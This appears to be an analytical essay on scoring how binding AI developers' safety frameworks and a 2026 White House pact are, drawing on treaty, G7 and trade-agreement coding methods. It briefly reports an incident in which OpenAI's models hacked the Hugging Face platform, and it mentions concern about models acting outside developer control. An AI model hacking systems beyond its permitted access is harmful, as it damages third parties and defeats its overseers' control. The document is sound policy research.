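# Measuring How Binding an AI Safety Commitment Is

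## What a binding commitment is and why its wording is scored

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models explains how it identifies, assesses and limits the severe risks those models might create. The usual examples are help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale hacking, and a model that acts outside its developer's control. Frameworks consist largely of commitments, which are statements in which the company undertakes some practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Outsiders read them to learn what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, but some commitments leave the company free to do nearly anything it could have done before. Researchers score the wording of frameworks to distinguish these commitments from the informative ones, using methods from studies of treaties, summit pledges and corporate human rights policies.

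### Safety frameworks and the Seoul pledges

OpenAI calls its version of these documents a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but the contents are more alike than the names. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, describes the typical framework as covering how the developer finds and assesses risks, which thresholds it watches, which safeguards it will use, when it would pause, and who in the company decides.

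Stelling and colleagues recommend linking thresholds and safeguards in an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of risk, the developer must have safeguards of a stated strength in place, and must pause development or deployment if it cannot achieve them. For example, if a model could talk a novice through growing a pathogen, the developer might need filters that block those requests, and security good enough to stop a thief from copying the model, before going ahead.

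Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023. The practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could check whether they had done so by looking at their websites. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so this second promise is less strict than it sounds.

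Stelling and colleagues found twelve companies with published frameworks, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count twelve in the second *International AI Safety Report*, but their figure is for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

### A firm commitment and a loose one

Here are two invented commitments on the same subject.

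> We will not release a model that scores above 50 per cent on Test T until an outside laboratory has confirmed, in a published report, that the safeguards listed in Annex A are working.

> Where appropriate, we may consider delaying the release of models that show concerning capabilities.

Suppose a developer's new model scores 80 per cent on Test T and alarms the developer's staff, and the developer releases it the next morning with no report or discussion. The release would break the firm commitment but not the loose one. It is hard to think of any conduct that would break the loose commitment, because "may" grants a permission the company already had, and "where appropriate" lets the company decide whether using that permission is ever appropriate.

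The bindingness of a text is how far its wording limits what the author may do without breaking the commitment, whether or not a court could enforce it. Commitment A binds more tightly than commitment B if every act that would break B would also break A, and some acts would break only A. By this test, the firm example clearly binds more tightly than the loose one.

Most real comparisons are harder. A promise to publish test results every quarter and a promise to delay a risky release each rule out some actions, but neither rules out everything the other does. To rank them, or to compare two frameworks with dozens of promises each, someone has to decide which features of the wording count and how much. Changing the firm commitment one phrase at a time reveals four such features.

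| Edit to the firm commitment | What the developer may now do | What weakens |
|---|---|---|
| "will not" becomes "will aim not to" | Release the model without a report, after trying to get one | Obligation |
| "scores above 50 per cent on Test T" becomes "has dangerous capabilities" | Decide for itself that the model is not dangerous | Precision |
| Add "unless a competitor has released a comparable model" | Release the model without a report once a rival has moved | Conditions and exits |
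| Delete "published" | Keep the report private, so that outsiders cannot tell what the laboratory confirmed | Verifiability |

Obligation is how far the wording requires an act, rather than recommending or permitting it. Precision is how exactly the wording specifies what the author must or must not do. Conditions make a commitment depend on some event, finding or act by others, and exits let the author suspend, override, amend or abandon it without breaking it. Verifiability is whether an outsider could tell from available evidence that the author had kept or broken the commitment.

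The edits in the table resemble what Stelling and colleagues found in real frameworks. Most of the developers they studied use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. Thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. Developers also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of naming them in advance.

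Stelling and colleagues allow that some of this discretion may be pragmatic, because nobody knows exactly what next year's models will be able to do. A developer that had committed to using Test T might discover that the test misses the most worrying abilities of its newest model, and it could then release that model without breaking its word. A tightly binding commitment can therefore be a bad one. Bindingness scores don't measure whether a commitment is good, and a reader who treats them as grades for safety will be misled.

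### Four senses of "binding"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short pact on AI safety at the White House. It has been called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as "morally binding". People who call a commitment binding may mean that its wording constrains the author, that a law backs it, that others would punish a breach, or that the author actually keeps it.

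The wording comes first. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of the "four layers" of control that the companies accepted. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, in training and in deployment, and that cover cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
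- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the system and receives reports from everyone else.

The companies also accepted that they should keep their models from hacking or otherwise entering technical systems in unintended ways.

Some of this is fairly definite, and a company with no board committee would plainly fall short. Much of the rest depends on wording the companies can interpret for themselves, such as how independent an auditor must be and what it means for a control to work. Mascellino mentions possible later laws, but the signatories took on the measures whether or not such laws ever come. None of the September accounts mentions an escape clause, though with text this general the signatories would hardly need one. The auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board,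 and neither Mascellino nor Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions any duty to publish them.

The signatories have since tightened one part. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December to hire their external auditors by the 31st of that month, and they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A deadline doesn't make a promise legally binding, but a company that has no auditor after that date has broken its word. Before December, there was no deadline for hiring an auditor.

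Legal obligations are separate from commitments. Mascellino writes that the pact creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The law can also constrain a company that has promised nothing. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud statute, which applies to OpenAI regardless of what it has pledged.

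"Morally binding" seems to refer mostly to the damage a breach would do to a company's reputation. Six companies signed in public, next to the president, and one that ignored the pact might lose customers, staff or political support. How much it would lose depends on who notices and who cares. Even the participants disagreed about what had happened. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start". People with such different expectations may not object to the same lapse. Trump said that the firms should police themselves. Asked about bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues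 companies for deceptive practices.

The text of the pact cannot show whether the companies keep it, because that depends on their conduct. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported, from company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Outsiders learned of this because the emails reached a newspaper. Conduct is also hard to judge without knowing what was promised. A developer that only ever says it "may consider" things will have a perfect record, so a count of kept promises favors vague commitments unless it also accounts for their wording.

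Of the four, two people can score only the constraint in the wording from the text alone. To judge the other three, they would need statutes, knowledge of the audience, or evidence of what the company did.

Developers' own wording matters more than it did, largely because the law has begun to use it. Most risk management in AI is still voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into legal requirements. California's SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to maintain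 a framework that meets set criteria and supply it to the EU's AI Office. Under SB 53, then, the developer writes part of the rule that the state may enforce against it. A sentence such as "we may consider a pause" gives the state very little to enforce, so a cautious company has a motive to write more sentences like it. How far this goes is uncertain, since Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

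### What a measure of wording needs

To score wording in a way that others can use, a researcher first needs to define a concept, such as obligation, and distinguish it from related concepts. The researcher then writes a codebook of rules for turning passages into scores. Coders, the people who do the scoring, use it to decide how to score "must", "should" and the many phrases in between.

The researcher then has to check that the scores are reliable. Reliability is how consistently independent coders, or repeated codings, give the same result. If one coder gives a passage 2 out of 10 and another gives it 8, the scores depend more on the coders than on the passage, and researchers can use statistics to measure how often this happens. Finally, the researcher has to check validity, which is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure.

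Reliability is much easier to obtain than validity, and it can mislead. For example, a researcher could crudely measure obligation by counting how often the word "will" occurs on each page. Any two careful people would get the same number, so the measure is almost perfectly reliable. But it is a poor measure of obligation, because "we will pause", "we will consider pausing where appropriate" and "we believe AI will transform medicine" each add one to the count. The researcher could catch this by asking contract lawyers who have not seen the counts to rank the same passages by how much they oblige the company, then comparing the lawyers' ranking with the ranking by count.

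Validity also depends on what a score is meant to measure. Stelling and colleagues graded each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, and published the score, supporting quotations and reasoning for all 780 judgements so that readers can check them. The median score was 18 per cent. That score reflects how far a framework commits to risk management practices used in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, not how binding its commitments are. A company that made a single, strictly binding promise on a narrow subject would still score close to zero. Stelling and colleagues list among the study's limitations that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that scoring involves subjective judgement.

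These scores are useful partly because developers revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific or weaker without clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a log of its changes, outsiders have trouble telling a sensible adaptation from a retreat. A coder who applies the same codebook to the old and new versions can at least show which sentences became weaker, and whether the cause was a softer verb, a vaguer threshold or a new escape clause.

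## Dividing a document into commitments that can be scored

A safety framework mixes promises with definitions, background on the risks and claims about the company's good intentions. Scorers first have to decide what counts as one item, which researchers call the unit of analysis. This choice determines the number of items to score, and so the denominator of any percentage. It is easy to overlook because readers can rarely tell from a finished score which unit was used.

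### Three kinds of item

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, counts each statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice. Stelling and colleagues start from their checklist of 65 criteria and search every framework for text relevant to each one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses affordance analysis, the study of what an object lets people do or stops them from doing. Each item in its analysis pairs a quoted feature of the document with a person or body that the feature affects.

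Each method gives a different result for one sentence in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The sentence lets OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, so the group cannot "filibuster".

Coggins and colleagues code this sentence twice, as allowing the leadership to bypass risk evaluations and as refusing any attempt by the advisory group to block the leadership. On a checklist like that of Stelling and colleagues, the sentence would be one piece of evidence about who makes decisions. Under Zhu's rules it would probably not count, since "can" is not on the list of commitment verbs and the sentence promises nothing. This is a weakness of counting commitments, because a clause that promises nothing can still undo the promises around it.

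The other methods also have problems. Coggins and colleagues list eleven pairings for three actors (the leadership, the advisory group and a committee of the board), but they give no rule for what counts as a feature. Another analyst might list twenty, so there is no fixed total from which to calculate a share. A checklist gives every company the same total, and a missing practice lowers the score, as it should. But a promise that no criterion covers doesn't affect the score.

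Zhu's method picks up unanticipated promises, but the number of commitments varies between documents. Zhu traced 73 from Anthropic's first policy and 17 from the 2024 version of the framework of Naver, a South Korean developer. A company could raise its share of firm commitments by deleting the vague ones, and subjects it never mentions would not count against it. Still, the commitment seems the best of the three items for measuring bindingness, because a company can keep or break it.

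### From a sentence to a coded change

Zhu's data include only sentences whose grammatical subject is the developer, whether as "we", the company's name or a named internal role. The sentence must also contain a commitment verb, from "must" and "will" down to "may" and "consider", or describe a practice in the present tense. Conditional promises ("if X, we will Y") are included, but descriptions of risks, definitions, other people's obligations and reports of past tests are not.

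Zhu treats the present tense as equal in strength to "must" because policy documents use it for standing commitments. So "we test every model before release" counts as a firm promise. This is reasonable for a document called a policy, though a company that stopped testing could say it had only described its practice at the time.

Zhu applies the inclusion rule more loosely than the codebook states it. One row in the data is a Google DeepMind threshold describing a model that has greatly sped up AI development, but not what the company will do in response. A strict reading of the codebook would exclude this row as a definition. Zhu counts it as a trigger, which is sensible because the threshold determines when other promises apply.

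Each commitment then goes into one of nine categories. Six concern evidence of danger: which risks the developer evaluates, what result counts as crossing a threshold, how it tests, which outsiders take part, what it discloses, and what it must do in response to a given result. The other three are governance, security, and safeguards that do not depend on a test result.

The next step is tracing. Zhu takes the commitments in one version of a framework and looks for the counterpart of each in the next version, meaning the passage that governs the same category and the same object. A commitment survives renumbering, rewording or a move to another section. Zhu then searches the newer version for commitments with no predecessor. Every commitment receives one of six outcomes:

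- retained, if nothing material changed;
- strengthened;
- weakened, which includes any commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another;
- removed;
- relocated, if it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations;
- added.

Matching a commitment to its counterpart in a later version takes judgement. OpenAI's first framework included a promise to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. Zhu first coded this promise as removed, then changed the code to weakened because the second version has a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Either reading is defensible, but the choice changes the count of removals.

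A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions. The scope and disclosure examples below are invented, and the rest come from Zhu's corpus.

| Dimension | Example of a weakening |
|---|---|
| Scope | A promise to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks loses the word "chemical" |
| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind drops "e.g. 2x" from its description of how much AI progress must accelerate |
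| Actor | xAI replaces a promise of external red-team testing, in which outside experts attack the safeguards |
| Obligation strength | Google DeepMind's safety cases, its written arguments that a model is safe, go from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure scope | A promise to publish results becomes a promise to send them to a regulator |
| Consequence | Meta's response to a high-risk model goes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

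Typographical fixes, new cross-references and rewording that leaves a commitment equally strong are not material changes. Dropping an item from a list is material if "including" introduces the list, because the list then sets the scope of the promise. It is not material if "for example" introduces the list, because the items are only illustrations.

Zhu considered three simpler methods. Counting every edit would have mixed spelling corrections with real changes. Tracking only the verbs would have missed changes to scope, actors or consequences, which make up most of the material changes in the corpus. Scoring each version against a checklist would have measured the level of the whole framework rather than the change in each promise.

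The corpus contains 43 framework texts from twelve developers, plus nine companion documents. The analysis covers only the seven developers that have published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, which produced 710 commitment instances. Instances are counted per pair, so a promise that xAI kept through five versions appears four times. Anthropic and xAI together account for more than half of the 710, so any pooled percentage depends heavily on those two companies.

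### How the G7 researchers count promises

Political scientists in the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group have faced the same problem for much longer. They have reported each year since 1996 on whether governments kept the promises in their summit communiqués, which requires rules for identifying those promises. The current rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026).

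Under the manual, a commitment must be discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and it must bind the group's members themselves. "Peace" is usually too general a goal to qualify, while "growth" qualifies because economists measure it. Verbs such as "pledge", "will" and "intend to" signal a commitment, "support" and "encourage" sometimes do, and "welcome" and "recognize the importance" don't. A statement about what another body should do counts only if the members control or strongly influence that body. A statement that "NATO should" do something can therefore be a G7 commitment but not a BRICS one, because no BRICS member belongs to NATO.

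The G7 definition and Zhu's serve different purposes. The Toronto researchers want promises whose fulfilment they can check, so they screen out vague statements before scoring. Zhu includes statements as weak as "may". Zhu's choice is better for measuring bindingness, because precision and obligation are part of what the score is meant to capture, and admitting only precise, binding statements guarantees fairly high scores on both. A framework with one firm promise and thirty sentences beginning "we may consider" would then look strict, because only the firm promise would be scored.

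The manual is more useful on compound sentences, which Zhu's published rules do not address. It separates the outcome a government wants from the instrument it will use. In its example, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and the development of alternative sources counts as two commitments, because it has one outcome and two instruments. In general, "and" splits a sentence unless the parts are very similar, while "or" does not, because doing either thing would satisfy the promise. A list after "including" does not automatically split a sentence either. A pledge to tackle terrorist financing that names seven sources of money is one commitment. Coders can divide a sentence only once, so a sentence with two instruments and three outcomes does not become six commitments.

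Juricevic (2000), an earlier member of the same research group, would have counted the energy pledge differently. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* treats a pledge to attain one goal by methods a, b and c as one commitment, because only different goals make commitments distinct. The 2026 manual partly keeps this view, since it also states that a series of measures toward one outcome does not usually make separate commitments.

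The disagreement also affects comparisons over time. By the manual's count, G7 leaders made 15 commitments at their first summit in 1975, 128 in 1996 and 150 in 2025. The manual also notes a recent trend toward breaking commitments into single instruments and outcomes, so some of the apparent growth may come from finer splitting.

### What splitting does to a percentage

Suppose a developer's whole framework consists of these four invented sentences, and a researcher wants to know what share of its commitments are firm.

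> 1. We will test every new model for biological risks, publish the results and report any failure to the government.
> 2. We may invite outside testers.
> 3. We may delay a release where appropriate.
> 4. We aim to improve our security over time.

If the researcher counts each sentence as one commitment, one of the four is firm (25 per cent). Splitting the opening sentence into testing, publishing and reporting gives six commitments, three of them firm (50 per cent), although the developer's wording is the same. Splitting can also lower the share. If the opening sentence were the only vague one and the other three were firm, splitting it would cut the firm share from 75 per cent to 50.

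Some of Zhu's rows raise this problem. One covers a passage on security audits in a 2025 Anthropic policy. In it, Anthropic plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management, and expects independent checks of its threat modelling, sample-based audits and regular test attacks by outside experts. Zhu codes the whole passage as one relocated commitment, but a coder who followed the Toronto rule on "and" could count two, or as many as five.

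Another Anthropic row combines a promise to pause training in certain circumstances with a promise to prepare staff for such pauses. Zhu codes the row as weakened because the newer policy contains a narrower promise to delay development. The newer passage Zhu quotes doesn't mention preparing staff, so splitting the row in two might have produced one weakening and one removal.

Zhu tested how the choice of unit affects the study's main measure, the share of material changes that a reader could not clearly identify from the developer's own account of the revision. Counted by commitment, the share is 64 per cent of 392 changes. Zhu then merged the changes by section of the document into 170 units. The share fell to 49 per cent when a section counted as announced if the developer had clearly announced any change in it, and to 58 per cent when a section counted as unannounced if more than half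 its changes were. Changelogs often describe a theme rather than each promise, so dividing a document more finely leaves more changes that no entry clearly covers.

No correct unit exists, so the practical remedy is to write the splitting rule into the codebook before coding begins, then report the result at two levels of division, as Zhu does. A finding that holds at both levels is much safer than one that depends on how a coder interpreted the word "and".

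### Which documents to divide

Developers also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a particular model and the tests it went through, and many publish safety research. Zhu leaves all of these out, as do Stelling and colleagues. Unlike a framework, a card records what a company did once rather than what it undertakes to do in general. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a kind of open-ended testing that Anthropic described in a 2022 paper. If the current framework does not mention this testing, nobody outside the company can tell whether it still happens. They also worry that counting every publication would favour large companies, which publish more.

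SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, counted everything public. *Time* reported that SaferAI rated Google DeepMind's risk management "weak" and Meta's "very weak". The later round used only the companies' frameworks, and Meta finished slightly ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies on much wider evidence, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta again.

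| Assessment | Evidence | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, 2024 | All public documents | "Weak" | "Very weak" |
| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall grade | Frameworks, model cards, research, benchmark results, a company survey and other evidence | C | D+ |

These reversals have other causes besides the choice of documents. According to the news site Semafor, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's first round, but Meta did not publish its framework until February 2025. The Future of Life Institute also looked at later versions of both frameworks, and its panel used its own weights. A difference of one point on a percentage scale is hardly a lead, either. But the institute's grades for safety frameworks alone put the two companies closer together, at C and C-, as one would expect if much of Google DeepMind's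 advantage came from its other publications.

A study of bindingness is better limited to frameworks, because a research paper doesn't commit its author to future action. The researcher still has to decide which documents count as part of a framework. Anthropic's 2026 revision moved its security-audit commitments from its main policy to a separate compliance document, where a shorter passage covers regular testing and independent review. The audit commitments therefore appear, in vaguer form, only if the researcher scores both documents.

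A version number may not identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of version 1.1 of its framework from models that would match or exceed the most capable ones in existence to only those that would exceed them. Two researchers who both scored "version 1.1" could have scored different promises, so Zhu stores a digital fingerprint of every file alongside its label.

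## Scoring how strongly the text obliges

After listing the commitments, a coder grades how strongly each one obliges the company. "We will pause" clearly obliges a company more than "we may pause", but it is harder to say how much more, where to place the verbs in between, and whether a promise with no legal force can oblige anyone at all. Researchers who study treaties and summits faced these problems long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks.

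### Three scales for treaties

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three scales to describe how law-like an international arrangement is. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state or other actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct by the general rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make new rules.

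Each scale is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone besides the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it had no legal force. Governments can trade one scale against another, accepting a detailed text because it isn't binding, or a vague one because a court will work out what it means, as American courts have done with antitrust law.

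Treating each scale as simply high or low gives eight combinations. Abbott and colleagues illustrate them with examples like these:

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property |
| High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
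| Low | High | Moderate | Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Low | Low | Moderate | World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of 7 |

The rows are ordered roughly from most to least law-like, with obligation weighted most heavily and precision least. Abbott and colleagues warn against reading them as a strict ranking, since the Vienna Convention may be more law-like than Agenda 21, which sits above it. The scales are also less independent in practice than in principle. States almost never give a court authority over rules that don't bind them, so two of the rows are marked "moderate", meaning administrative authority only.

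Abbott and colleagues deliberately excluded compliance from the definition, because including it would make it impossible to ask whether more law-like rules are better kept. They also excluded how demanding the rules are. A non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty.

### Legal status and wording

For obligation, Abbott and colleagues list six indicators, from strongest to weakest.

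| Indicator | Example |
|---|---|
| Unconditional obligation, with signs that the parties intend to be legally bound | The rule that a diplomatic mission's archives are inviolable at any time, wherever they are |
| Political treaty with implicit conditions | A formally binding treaty that states expect each other to drop if their interests change |
| Reservations, contingent obligations and escape clauses | The UN climate convention, under which states act after considering their national priorities |
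| Hortatory obligation, which urges more than it requires | The duty of International Monetary Fund members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies |
| Norms from bodies that cannot make law; recommendations and guidelines | UN General Assembly declarations |
| Explicit denial of any intent to be legally bound | The Helsinki Final Act |

This list mixes a text's legal status with its wording, and the two can give opposite rankings. Abbott and colleagues note that many UN declarations state what look like unconditional obligations, although the bodies that adopted them cannot make law. The list ranks these declarations below the monetary fund's "endeavor", a weak verb in a binding treaty, but a ranking by wording alone would put the declarations higher.

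Safety frameworks resemble the UN declarations in that a company can write "we will not release" in a document that no court would enforce. On a strictly legal scale, this would score about as low as "we may delay release". Legal status can also change while the words stay the same. When California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the state could punish a large developer for breaking its published framework, even if the developer had not changed the text. A measure of bindingness therefore has to keep the wording half of the list and record the legal half separately.

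The University of Toronto researchers who track G7 promises made a similar choice. Their manual cites Abbott and colleagues on obligation but applies the idea in a political rather than a legal sense. They had little alternative. The G7 is in the bottom row of the table of combinations, so a legal scale would give every promise its leaders have made the same grade.

In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), Martha Finnemore and Stephen Toope argued that the whole scheme reduces law to formal rules, courts and the settlement of disputes, and neglects custom and the sense of legitimacy that leads people to feel obliged. Abbott and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They called theirs a working definition, said they were not trying to settle what law is, and allowed that non-binding declarations can gradually shape what states expect of each other. They defended a narrow definition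 on practical grounds, because a few identifiable attributes let researchers sort agreements and then study the effects of each attribute.

That is a good defence of a measuring tool, but the objection still applies to anyone who scores frameworks. Suppose two companies publish the same sentence, but at one of them the engineers helped write it and would resign if the company ignored it. The sentence obliges that company more, and nobody could discover this by studying the wording.

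### Enforceable wording in trade agreements

The simplest way to grade wording is with a yes or a no. Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir did this in *Beyond the WTO?* (2010) for 14 trade agreements signed by the European Union and 14 signed by the United States. They listed 52 policy areas, 14 of which were already subject to WTO rules. For each area they asked whether an agreement covered it, and then whether the agreement contained an obligation worded clearly enough to enforce. For example, an article saying that the parties will cooperate on education covers education without obliging anyone to do anything definite.

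The European agreements covered many more of the 38 new areas than the American ones, but much of that extra text contained no enforceable obligation. Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir called this "legal inflation".

The same two questions would be useful for safety frameworks, where checklists tend to give credit for raising a subject. One criterion in Stelling and colleagues' study is whether a company has procedures for escalating an incident. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, scored 50 per cent because its framework describes several responses in some detail but makes every step discretionary. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each scored 10 per cent or less. On the trade scholars' questions, xAI would get a yes for coverage and a no for obligation, and a reader would learn more from those two answers than from its 50 per cent score.

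However, a yes-or-no score is too crude for commitments of middling strength. "We will aim not to release the model" and "we may delay the release" would probably both score no, but a company that made no effort to hold back the model would have broken only the first.

### High-binding and low-binding verbs

The Global Governance Program at Toronto also uses two grades, but assigns them mainly by the verb used. Its 2026 manual applies the grades to statements that have already passed its test for commitments.

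| Grade | Verbs and phrases |
|---|---|
| High binding | Promote, adopt, implement, build, take actions, enhance, align, dismantle |
| Low binding, because the members promise no more than before | Remain committed, reaffirm, reiterate, explore all options, continue, sustain, support, develop a roadmap |
| Low binding, because the action is weak | Consider, monitor, assess, reflect on, stand ready, prepare, attend a meeting |

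This method is fast, and the manual uses it to describe half a century of summits. By its count, 93 per cent of the commitments at the first summit in 1975 were high binding, compared with 51 per cent in 1996. The 2025 figure is 60 per cent, but it covers only 20 priority commitments, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

The main criterion is whether members promise to do more than before, which measures ambition. This suits summits, where leaders often fill a communiqué by repeating last year's promises, but not safety frameworks, which mostly state standing practice. To use two invented examples, the manual's lists would rate "we will continue to test every model before release" as low binding and "we will promote a culture of safety" as high binding, even though a single untested release would break the first promise and it is hard to say what would break the second.

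The manual's rules for unlisted verbs cause a different problem. Coders look up a new verb in a dictionary and place it by the strength of its definition. "Strive" counts as strong because the dictionary defines it as trying hard, but a commitment to try hard can be met without succeeding. In OpenAI's framework, for example, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group "will strive" to recommend measures that disrupt as little as possible, and it would meet that commitment even if it tried and failed.

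The lists are also inconsistent. An older part of the manual, which the researchers used as a first step in grading verbs, lists "continue to" as a clear sign of a commitment and "promote" as a doubtful one. That step would make "continue to" strong and "promote" weak, the reverse of the newer lists. Coders who relied on different chapters would grade the same communiqué differently.

The worked examples show that context often decides the grade. Of 29 climate commitments from G20 summits, the manual grades 13 high and 16 low. It gives a low grade to a statement that leaders "support" making a climate fund operational, but a high grade to a promise that their actions "will support" sustainable development. It grades "we are committed" high and "we remain collectively committed" low. "Will" and "remain" seem to matter at least as much as the main verb, which is an argument for grading those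 words directly.

### The ladder from "must" to "may"

Lawyers have long distinguished mandatory words from permissive ones. Zhu uses that distinction, as catalogued in a treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, for a scale of obligation that runs from "must" down to "may". "Will", "should" and "aim to" are the obvious steps in between. One way to check the order is to put each term into the same invented sentence and ask what conduct would violate it.

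| Wording | Conduct that would break it |
|---|---|
| We must test every model before release | Releasing an untested model |
| We will test every model before release | Releasing an untested model |
| We should test every model before release | Releasing an untested model, if "should" expresses a promise; otherwise nothing |
| We aim to test every model before release | Releasing an untested model without having tried to test it |
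| We may test models before release | Nothing |

The rungs are clearly not evenly spaced. "Must" and "will" differ in tone, but the same act by a company would break either one. The step from "aim to" down to "may" matters more, because a company can fail to aim for something but can't break a statement that it "may" do it. Numbering the rungs from 5 to 1 and averaging them would treat these two steps as equal. A coder can safely say that a commitment has moved down the ladder, but not what percentage of its strength it has lost.

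The order of the middle rungs is also disputable. "Should" can be advice or a mild order, depending on who is speaking. The Toronto manual generally assumes that leaders who write "should" in a communiqué intend to act, though it still grades the verb as weak. In a company's policy, "models should be tested" may be an instruction to staff, a hope or a remark about good practice elsewhere. "Aim to" at least clearly refers to the company's own effort, but outsiders can rarely see how hard it tried.

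Another problem is that the ladder grades verbs regardless of their subject. The lowest rung is right for "may" when a company permits itself to do something it could have done anyway. But OpenAI's framework also states that the company's board "may" reverse decisions by its leadership. Permission for the board limits the leadership, just as a treaty right for one state is usually a duty for another. Abbott and colleagues observe that treaties typically express rights with the word "may". Putting every "may" on the lowest rung would therefore underrate one of the stronger checks in OpenAI's framework.

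### Affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework

Coggins and colleagues' affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework grades how strongly each feature pushes or restrains the people it affects, rather than grading verbs. The concept of an affordance comes from ecological psychology, and co-author Jenny Davis helped devise the version they use. In this version, an object can "request" or "demand" an action, and it can "encourage", "discourage" or "refuse" an action that someone wants to take. "Allow" is neutral. For example, a painted line on a road requests that drivers keep to their side, while a concrete barrier demands it. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest terms because people cannot work around them.

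Coggins and colleagues first compare the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 categories. OpenAI prioritizes testing for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They find that the framework doesn't require evaluation in any of the 24 categories. It requests some evaluation in three, requests some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18.

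They then code the features that affect OpenAI's three main decision-makers.

| Who is affected | Feature of the framework | Coded effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) | Appoints the Safety Advisory Group | Requests that the leadership alone decide who carries out evaluations |
| Leadership | Is responsible for resources | Requests that the leadership alone decide how much to spend on evaluations |
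| Leadership | Can make decisions without the advisory group | Allows the leadership to bypass evaluations |
| Leadership | Can reject the group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee | Allows rejection; requests accountability to the committee |
| Leadership | No longer has "low" and "medium" risk levels to apply | Encourages release of models with "medium" capabilities |
| Board committee | Can see processes, review decisions and require reports | Requests oversight |
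| Board committee | Is part of a board that may reverse decisions | Requests intervention when necessary |
| Advisory group | Reviews test results and recommends next steps | Requests safeguards at "high" and "critical" levels; discourages them at "medium" |
| Advisory group | Should use tests that keep pace with frequent releases | Requests fast evaluation |
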